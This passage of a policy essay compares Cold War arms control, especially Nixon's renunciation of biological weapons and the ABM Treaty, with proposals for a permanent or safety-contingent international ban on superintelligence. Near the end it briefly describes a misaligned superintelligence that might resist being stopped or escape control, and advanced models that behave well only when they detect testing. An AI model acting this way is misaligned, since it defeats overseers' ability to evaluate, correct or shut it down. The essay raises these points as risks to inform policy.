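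The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on the order of the steps toward international control of atomic weapons. Baruch wanted the international authority operating before the United States gave up its bombs, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and abandon its own project while America was still armed. Soviet diplomats wanted to ban and destroy the bombs first and settle the controls later, which would have disarmed America before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. A UN commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

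Historians disagree about whether Truman's officials expected Moscow to accept the plan. The officials never had to keep their side of the bargain, so the plan is weak evidence of what they would have done. It does show that a country with a monopoly can see a reason to trade it away. Many American scientists expected the Soviet Union to have a bomb within about five years, so the United States was offering to give up a lead it would probably lose anyway. It would also have kept the engineers who knew how to make bombs, which would have helped if the agreement had collapsed.

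### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

By 1969, after about 25 years of developing biological weapons, the United States had agents that could kill people, make them too ill to fight, or destroy crops. The army's stocks included over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents.

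Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of them. The staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, summarised the results that October. They considered biological weapons cheap and highly toxic, but also unreliable and hard to control, since nobody could be confident of confining an outbreak to its target. Retaliating with disease would be slow, because the United States would have to notice the attack, strike back, and then wait for people to fall ill. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, biological weapons would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done.

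The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Incapacitating agents might help against a poorly equipped enemy that could not retaliate, but hardly anywhere else. The staff also did not think the country needed biological weapons to deter an attack. In the summary's section on chemical weapons, they recorded the argument that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack, and the same reasoning applies to a biological one.

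The staff also thought a full biological arsenal would do "unacceptable" political damage, with no military gain to offset it. Every agency, except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), wanted to keep only defensive research.

Nixon agreed and announced the decision on 25 November. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), he said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), renounced every method of biological warfare and directed Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. It had no expiry date and did not depend on Soviet behaviour. In February 1970, Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that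 living things produce. The government destroyed the stocks in 1971 and 1972, according to the biological weapons specialist Milton Leitenberg in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

Nixon guarded against the possibility that the Soviet Union would continue its programme. He allowed research into offensive uses of disease where defence required it, and ordered the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to keep monitoring other countries' programmes. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he said that the decision would not leave the country "vulnerable to surprise" by an enemy that ignored such restraints. He or a later president could also have reversed the order with another, at least until the 1972 convention made the policy a treaty obligation.

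Some evidence suggests the weapons were better than the review implied. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the programme as having "finally reached fruition" just when Nixon ended it. But even a working weapon can be of little use to a country that has something more reliable.

In the same order, Nixon promised not to use chemical weapons first, but he kept about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agent to deter and answer a chemical attack. The National Security Council staff believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in chemical warfare in Europe, and they could describe a battlefield use for the American stocks. If the United States answered gas with gas, Soviet soldiers would also have to fight in masks and protective clothing. Protesters objected to both chemical and biological weapons, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both in war. The main difference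 was that chemical weapons still seemed to have a military use.

The United States eventually accepted a permanent ban on chemical weapons in a 1993 convention, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The ban also bound the convention's other members and included inspections.

### The secret Soviet programme

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons before Nixon's announcement. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then worked out the final text with the United States. More than 100 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons.

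The Soviet government was expanding its own programme at the same time. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has had, and says it continued under Russia into the 1990s at least. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, deaths the Soviet authorities blamed on bad meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed all along.

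The Biological Weapons Convention was easy to violate because, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes, it did not allow inspections. Nixon's advisers had described intelligence on biological weapons as very limited and the threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable". Nixon accepted a ban he could not verify because Soviet cheating would not have changed his plans much. The United States would have answered a Soviet biological attack with other weapons.

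The lack of inspections also hurt the United States, which had stopped its programme. Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the Soviet programme, think that Soviet officials increased anthrax production partly because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same (Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion. Defensive research can look very like offensive research from outside, and a Senate investigation found in 1975 that the CIA had secretly kept a small stock of agents, including smallpox and 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. With inspections, the United States might have been able to show that its large programme was over.

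But much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, so *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* calls verification "difficult, if not impossible." When negotiators finally drafted a monitoring system, the United States refused to support it in 2001. Officials doubted that it would catch cheats and, by Wampler's account, worried that it would expose defensive research and companies' secrets.

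The United States did not restart its programme after Yeltsin's admission. It has also remained in the convention, even though the State Department has found Russia, China and North Korea in breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

A different treaty shows how unusual that is. In 1987 Washington and Moscow permanently banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of breaking that ban too, and left the treaty in 2019. American commanders wanted these missiles, partly because China had many and was not bound by the ban, but they had no similar desire for anthrax weapons.

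### Arms control as a way to lock in an advantage

Maurer identifies three purposes governments have had for arms control. Some people want disarmament, to shrink arsenals and weaken the groups that profit from them. Others want stability, and would restrict weapons that tempt a country to strike first. The third purpose is advantage. A government might agree to limits because they hold back its rival more than itself, or because they postpone a competition until it is better placed to win. On that view, a government should drop an agreement when it stops being useful.

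His main example is the ABM Treaty. Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency, wanted to ban missile defences because a country that could stop most of an enemy's retaliation might be tempted to attack first. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought America could win at missile defence because it had better electronics and computers, and they had planned a dozen sites.

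Congress was reluctant to pay for more than two antimissile sites. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, then came to support a treaty, since it would hold the Soviet Union to the level that Congress would fund. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, they pushed for four American sites to every Soviet one. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one. The United States opened its single site, in North Dakota, in 1975 and shut it within months, so at that stage the treaty constrained it very little.

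The officials who wanted an advantage kept the right to do research and some testing, though this made Soviet cheating harder to spot. They also insisted on a clause that let either country leave if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Smith could see the treaty as a permanent ban on a dangerous technology, while Laird could see it as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until America was ready. By the late 1990s many conservatives thought the technology was ready. George W. Bush announced American withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect the following June. Maurer regards this as, in some ways, the natural result of what Laird and Packard intended.

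Some of the people who negotiate an agreement with no end date can still regard it as a temporary pause. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also made American restraint conditional on Soviet restraint, and the Soviet Union had dissolved ten years before the United States withdrew.

In a later book, Maurer extends the argument to all of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced the ABM Treaty. He argues that American leaders used the talks to steer nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was strong. He has some support from a 1969 memo to Nixon, in which Kissinger wanted an agreement that would preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

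Such plans can backfire. The other agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* finds that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a large build-up. The Soviet Union soon put several warheads on its own missiles, which were bigger than the American ones and could carry more.

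The Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved an advantage more successfully. It let the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep theirs, while every other member promised never to get one. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The treaty constrained the United States a little, because it could no longer help an ally get the bomb. That was one reason Nixon opposed it as a candidate in 1968, according to *Nixon and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013). But the permanent limit fell on countries without nuclear weapons, and the United States went on building its own.

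Every limit on America's long-range nuclear weapons has had an end date. The last of them, the New START treaty with Russia, expired in February 2026. The Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia to Continue Compliance* (2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, as saying he knew of no informal agreement to keep to the treaty's limits.

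### Did norms or fear matter?

Maurer's thesis fits the missile treaties well, but it does not explain why Nixon bothered to renounce biological weapons. Governments often keep weapons of doubtful value for decades. If Nixon wanted only to save money, he could have quietly let the stocks decay.

Public disgust gave the government a reason to renounce biological weapons openly instead of quietly neglecting them. It was under pressure at home and abroad over its use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes, and giving up biological weapons was an easy way to answer the critics. Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, gave him studies that stressed the weapons' high risks and limited use. Nixon was also eager for the credit, and had Kissinger tell White House staff that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor,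 could not have achieved it.

Nixon himself probably cared little about the norm. Wellerstein, drawing on the historian Francis Gavin, quotes him privately dismissing the convention as "the silly biological warfare thing, which doesn't mean anything". He was just as dismissive of SALT, which weakens any account that credits him with a careful plan to exploit it, though Laird and Packard clearly had one. Nixon may have signed so many agreements partly because he didn't think they mattered.

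Fear of losing control is harder to assess. Nixon gave it as his main reason in public, and his advisers had said in secret, when they had no public to persuade, that the weapons were uncontrollable. But they treated this largely as a military defect, because a commander can't plan around a weapon with unpredictable effects. The secret record has much less about the danger to humanity than Nixon's speech does.

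Norms and fear of an epidemic gave Nixon reasons to renounce biological weapons, and he had little reason to keep them because their military value was low. There is no recorded case in which a norm alone led the United States to permanently give up a weapon it considered vital. The Baruch Plan might have been one if Moscow had accepted it.

### Which conditions hold for superintelligence?

Several conditions seem to have made a permanent limit acceptable. No single case met all of them, and half a dozen cases are too few to prove a rule.

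| Condition | Where it held | Does it hold for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| The country has a good substitute | Biological weapons | Disputed |
| The weapon is hard for its owner to control | Biological weapons | Yes, on present knowledge |
| The limit leaves the country ahead | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not if China can reach the same limit |
| Undetected cheating would be tolerable | Biological weapons | Probably not |
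| Serious cheating is easy to see | ABM Treaty | Partly |
| The government runs the work itself | Biological weapons | No |

Whether nuclear weapons could substitute for superintelligence depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Matt Sheehan doubts that it could. If he is right, nuclear weapons could protect the United States from a country with superintelligence, much as they protected it from Soviet anthrax. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, as Scott Bessent reportedly fears, the United States would have no substitute. Forgoing superintelligence might also mean giving up a great deal of civilian value, which biological weapons did not have.

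The condition about control holds more strongly than it did in 1969. An epidemic can spread beyond its target, but a misaligned superintelligence might also make plans and resist attempts to stop it. However, Nixon heard about the danger from his own officials after a review he had ordered, while Trump has heard about it mostly from scientists and company executives.

The greatest difference between superintelligence and biological weapons is how much a cheater could gain. The Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme for two decades, but the United States remained about as safe as before because its nuclear weapons still deterred attack. A secret superintelligence might give its owner a decisive advantage within months. A president could not accept that risk as Nixon could accept the risk of hidden anthrax, so a permanent limit on superintelligence would need much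 better verification than the 1972 convention had.

Missile defences were easier to check because they needed huge radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites can also spot large data centres. But if researchers found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, inspectors' task would be more like checking for biological weapons, where a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant.

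It would also be harder to exempt research from a ban on superintelligence. When Nixon renounced biological weapons, he could still let scientists study small amounts of a pathogen to make vaccines, because that work didn't require an arsenal. Researchers trying to learn how to control a superintelligence might want to build a system nearly as capable, and a ban that allowed this would leave its members a short step from breaking it.

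Nixon could also end the biological programme with a three-page memorandum, because the army ran it and hardly anyone stood to make money from it. Frontier AI, however, is being built by private companies whose investors expect enormous profits. A president who wanted to stop them would probably need a new law, and would face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world.

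## Could the doctrine accept a permanent ceiling on AI?

A permanent ceiling could be compatible with the primacy doctrine if American officials cared more about how much AI the country can run than about having the most capable model, or if they concluded that nobody would ever be able to control superintelligence. The Trump administration holds neither view. A ban that lasted only until superintelligence could be built safely would be easier to accept, because the United States could still try to build it first once the ban ended. But someone would have to decide when to lift the ban, and the American and Chinese governments would each want a veto.

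### The argument that it could not

Primacy and a permanent ceiling seem incompatible for these reasons:

1. Under the doctrine, the United States must stay ahead of every other country in AI.
2. Under a fixed ceiling, the leading country has to stop at the limit, while its rival can keep improving until it gets there too.
3. The frontier lead therefore vanishes, and the leader cannot restore it without breaking the limit.
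4. A lasting ceiling also needs inspectors from outside the country, and the doctrine's supporters reject outside control.
5. So nobody can hold the doctrine and accept a permanent ceiling.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead of China when its best model reaches the ceiling. American companies stop there, while Chinese companies continue at their old pace and reach the ceiling eight months later. From then on, the frontier lead is zero. The eight-month lead is invented but plausible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

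Now suppose the United States also has 70% of the two countries' computing power. Both countries' best systems are equally capable and need the same computing power to run, so America can run about 2.3 times as many as China. This advantage is worth little where the single best system wins, as in chess, because adding equally good players doesn't produce a better one. It is worth more in programming, where additional equally good programmers produce more software, and in much of the other work that governments and companies want from AI.

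Whether the ceiling ends American primacy depends on which of these facts primacy is about. The White House's AI Action Plan gives some support to both answers, since it calls for America to have the most powerful AI systems in the world and also to "lead the world in creative and transformative application" of them. Under a ceiling, the United States could at best share first place for the most powerful system, but it could still lead in using AI, perhaps for decades. American officials talk much more about being ahead than about running more copies, so the incompatibility argument fits their version of the doctrine, though not every version that someone could reasonably call primacy.

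The objection about inspection is weaker. Michael Kratsios objected to control by international bodies, but two rivals could inspect each other, as the United States agreed to do in missile treaties with Moscow. Inspecting AI would be more intrusive, though, because an inspector learns much more about how to build a model from reading its training code than about how to build a missile from counting missiles.

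### Why permanence costs more than a pause

A pause and a permanent ceiling can set the same limit on AI, but a country gives up much more under the ceiling. A country with 70% of the computing power has a good chance of regaining its lead after a pause. If only superintelligence could find a particular cure, a three-year pause would delay that cure by three years, whereas a permanent ceiling would mean that people never get it.

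A permanent ceiling also has much longer to fail. Suppose the chance that someone breaches it is a constant 2% a year. The chance that it survives *n* years is then 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The table compares this with two lower yearly chances.

| Years | Survival at 2% a year | Survival at 0.5% a year | Survival at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 78% | 95% |
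| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |

A limit that looks reliable as a three-year pause will therefore probably fail as a permanent ceiling. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly describes nuclear deterrence as almost certain to fail in the long run, even though governments behave as if it will work forever.

For a believer in primacy, the worst breach is one by China. An American president who accepts a pause has to trust inspectors to hold Xi Jinping to it for a few years. Under a permanent ceiling, the president also has to trust them to do the same with every later Chinese leader and any other government that acquires enough chips.

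Even on this calculation, a ceiling could still be useful. If the chance of a breach is 2% a year, the first comes after 50 years on average, which is a long time to work on alignment, and inspectors might stop a breach before it led to superintelligence. The yearly chance could also fall as countries got used to the limit and better at checking compliance. However, the falling cost of training is a strong reason to expect it to rise.

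#### A limit that has to keep falling

Most proposals limit capability indirectly, by capping the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year.

Their own proposal would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to do that many. After five years of progress at the estimated rate, reaching the same capability would take 243 times fewer operations, so the sixteen chips could do it in three days and a single chip in seven weeks.

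Governments would have to cut the permitted number of operations by two-thirds every year to keep capability at the same level. The United States would therefore be accepting a series of ever stricter limits rather than a single one. Eventually the limits would cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think nobody should.

The alternative is to ban research that makes training cheaper. Scher and colleagues propose this reluctantly, saying that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would prohibit work that significantly advances general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or makes such systems much cheaper to train, but would allow narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Their proposal conflicts with the White House's Action Plan, which gives priority to research that would "preserve America's leadership in discovering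 new and transformative paradigms".

### The strongest case that it could

#### Locking in an advantage

A ceiling would shift the competition from building the best model to having the most chips and customers, where America is strong. In a race to superintelligence, one Chinese breakthrough or theft could wipe out the American lead for good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that at most one country can win such a race, and that it might not be the United States. A cautious leading country could well prefer a contest where it has a 70–30 advantage to one it might lose outright.

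Defenders of the doctrine can reply that a ceiling would not preserve the American chip advantage. If American computing power grew by 30% a year and Chinese computing power by 50%, China would catch up in about six years. That could happen without a ceiling too, but then American companies could use their early advantage to build better models. Under a ceiling they could only run more copies of the same models. They might also lose customers, since buyers have less reason to pay extra for an American model when a cheap Chinese one is just as capable.

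The reply is convincing about a ceiling lasting generations, but the chip advantage might survive for ten years or so, especially if Washington kept its export controls.

#### Losing control means losing primacy

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, they differ so much in speed and understanding that the fern would control nothing. If humanity loses control of AI, he adds, the US government loses control of the United States and the Communist Party loses control of China. He describes their race as deciding "which nation superintelligence gets first".

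*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* presents the same danger in terms of international relations. No authority stands above states today, but a country with a decisive advantage might become one. A superintelligence that escaped control might become that authority instead, leaving America subordinate along with everyone else. A policy meant to keep America first should therefore rule out building such a system, however far behind China is.

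Supporters of primacy can accept all this and still reject a permanent ceiling, because the argument applies only to a superintelligence that nobody can control. One that its owner could control would be enormously valuable, and some people who want a ban agree. Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he said that such a system would probably give its owner "a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world", though he also questioned whether controlling a superintelligence makes sense. A supporter of primacy might conclude that the United States should wait until researchers have solved alignment and then build it first.

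Justifying a permanent ceiling on these grounds would require showing that control will always be impossible. Aguirre thinks this "approaches a mathematical fact", but he concedes that the formal results are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and he hopes that some very different design might be provably safe. The present evidence supports a long delay much better than a permanent ceiling. If American officials became convinced that control was impossible, the doctrine would give them a reason to want a ceiling and to impose it on everyone else.

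#### Dominance without superintelligence

Aguirre's other argument appeals more directly to people who want American power. He thinks AI becomes most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, as people do. He would ban superintelligence, strictly regulate anything close to that combination, and encourage what he calls Tool AI, which stays under human control. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but narrow. Aguirre says its developers used about 100,000 times less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4.

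He wants the US government to launch an Apollo project for secure and trustworthy AI instead of a Manhattan Project to build AGI. It would develop security features for chips, use AI to rewrite existing software so that hackers cannot break into it, and fund AI for science. He argues that this would make the country safer than a race would, and that trustworthy tools are a source of national power. Much of what American officials hope to get from AI, including exports, factory automation and better weapons, does not obviously require more than such tools.

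Aguirre wants the United States and China each to decide for itself that it does not want superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement so that neither has to worry about the other. He cites genetically engineered soldiers as a precedent, saying armies could probably produce them but have chosen not to. It makes sense for the decisions to come before the agreement because, as he admits, outsiders have a poor record of stopping major powers from developing a technology they badly want.

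A supporter of primacy would answer that Tool AI keeps a country in first place only as long as nobody has anything better. If China secretly built a superintelligence and could control it, American tools might be no match for it. The Apollo project would also make the United States stronger even without a ceiling on AI, so the government could pursue the project and still race.

The proposal has also become more burdensome for American companies. Aguirre suggested capping training at 10²⁷ operations, which in March 2025 was more than anyone had used to train a model, and he expected governments might have to lower the cap as methods improved. AI now does a large part of developers' own research, so a cap low enough to prevent superintelligence might force them to give up systems they already rely on.

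Tool AI is nevertheless the most promising way to reconcile the doctrine with a ceiling, because officials could still pursue American leadership in it. Even Aguirre does not insist on a permanent ceiling. He would let humanity go further later, given strong safety guarantees and a worldwide discussion.

### What a draft agreement would require

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is unusually detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary. A forerunner, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The table lists the main terms of the 2025 draft.

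| Subject | What the draft requires | What a believer in primacy might object to |
|---|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | American companies could not train a better successor to their best models |
| Existing models | No further training run above 10²³ operations | Companies could improve their models only slightly |
| Approval | American and Chinese inspectors, on site, must both approve any run above 10²² operations | China could stop a training run in Texas |
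| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility | China would learn where nearly all American AI hardware is |
| Changes | The United States and China must both agree | America could not loosen a limit alone |
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | The agreement sets no date for building superintelligence |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice, during which the country gives up or disables its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment | A country that left could not use its chips to race |

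The limit on training new models is lower than the amount of computation leading companies already use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, with more than 10²⁵ operations each, ten times the limit. Companies could keep running these older models for permitted purposes.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but the loss might be slow. The most capable American models took far more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and Chinese companies could not lawfully train equivalents from scratch. As long as the ban on research worked, the draft would be closer to freezing the American lead than to setting a ceiling that China could reach, and premise 2 of the incompatibility argument would largely fail. But a frozen lead might make the agreement unacceptable to Beijing, which could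 demand access to the American models or a higher limit for itself.

The draft would also give the United States considerable power over the rest of the world. The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto its decisions. Countries outside the agreement could not get advanced AI chips. The United States would be ahead of every country except China. That falls short of primacy, but it is a better position than the United States could be sure of after a race.

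The vetoes weaken enforcement, though. A country can ask for a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours once the council approves. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would also use its own satellites and spies. Still, inspections that China could veto would do little to reassure a president who already doubted Chinese promises.

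#### How hard it would be to leave

A country could withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its "supreme interests", as under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But leaving that treaty freed the United States to build missile defences, whereas a country leaving this agreement would first have to hand over or disable the chips it might want to use. Other members could still act against it if they had credible evidence it was trying to build superintelligence. They would normally begin with sanctions, but the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort.

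These terms would deter a small country, but it is hard to see who could enforce them against the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, and either could simply keep its chips. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are hard to make work in practice, and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. One remedy they mention is a pair of kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's large clusters. That would make withdrawal much less attractive, but it would also let Beijing disable most of America's AI, which believers in primacy could not easily accept.

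The draft may also be out of date already. Scher and colleagues warned that limits on training would not be enough once AI could do much of the work of developing AI. Governments would then also have to control how companies run their existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. AI has taken over a good deal of that work since they wrote, so both countries would probably have to accept stricter terms in a version written today.

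MIRI describes a path on which governments adopt the agreement in stages. In the early stages, the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs and promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The incident channel from September 2026 resembles the proposed secure channels, but neither government has agreed to announce its training runs.

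### Would a safety-contingent ban be a workable compromise?

The agreement Scher and colleagues propose has no fixed duration, but they intend it to end. The last stage of their plan is the safe introduction of superintelligence, perhaps after decades. For a supporter of primacy, this is much better than a permanent ceiling. The United States would give up the chance to build superintelligence now, while its makers might lose control of it, but keep the chance to build it later, when they might be able to control it. If the United States still had most of the computing power, it would be the country most likely to build it first.

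The articles themselves contain no test for lifting the ban. Scher and colleagues suggest some possible conditions in the accompanying paper:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments can prevent misuse and stop the technology from spreading.
- Any superintelligence project is cautious and under worldwide monitoring.

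These conditions are more specific than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but people could still disagree for years about whether the world had met them.

Testing a finished system would not be enough to establish that it is safe. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe system one time in 20, and developers submit ten unsafe systems. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A capable system might also behave well only because it knows that someone is testing it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that today's most advanced models can often tell. It therefore makes sense that Scher and colleagues also ask for a long record of successful research. Such a record takes years to build and requires judgment to assess, so the choice of judge matters a great deal.

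| Who judges | Who could end the ban too early? | Who could keep it forever? |
|---|---|---|
| Each government for itself | Either government | Neither alone |
| The United States and China by consensus | Only both together | Either government |
| An independent panel of scientists | The panel, if governments obey it | The panel |
| The developers | Any developer | None alone |

The Trump administration would presumably prefer to judge for itself whether the test has been met, perhaps with advice from CAISI. But if each government can declare the test met, the ban lasts only until one of them wants to build superintelligence. Developers have an even more obvious interest in passing their own systems. A panel of scientists would be more neutral, but it would have the kind of international authority that Kratsios rejected.

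The remaining option, the joint decision in the draft, is the safest of the four against lifting the ban too early, because one government's mistake would not be enough to lift it. But the country that expects to lose the race afterwards has a reason to say that the test is never met. If the United States had 70% of the computing power, China could keep the ban in place permanently by continuing to ask for more evidence. Washington could then face a permanent ceiling when it had agreed only to a ban that would end once the safety test was met.

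The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on what the winner would owe the loser. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. A government should value a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources more than a 20% chance of all of them, since the first few per cent matter most. With a guaranteed share, China would have less reason to block the end of the ban.

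The United States would have to promise to share power at the moment of its greatest advantage, which would be hard for an administration that counts a tie as failure. China would also need a way to enforce the promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that once one side has superintelligence, it no longer has an incentive to share. The two countries would therefore have to agree on the shares and how to enforce them while the ban still held and neither could be sure of winning.
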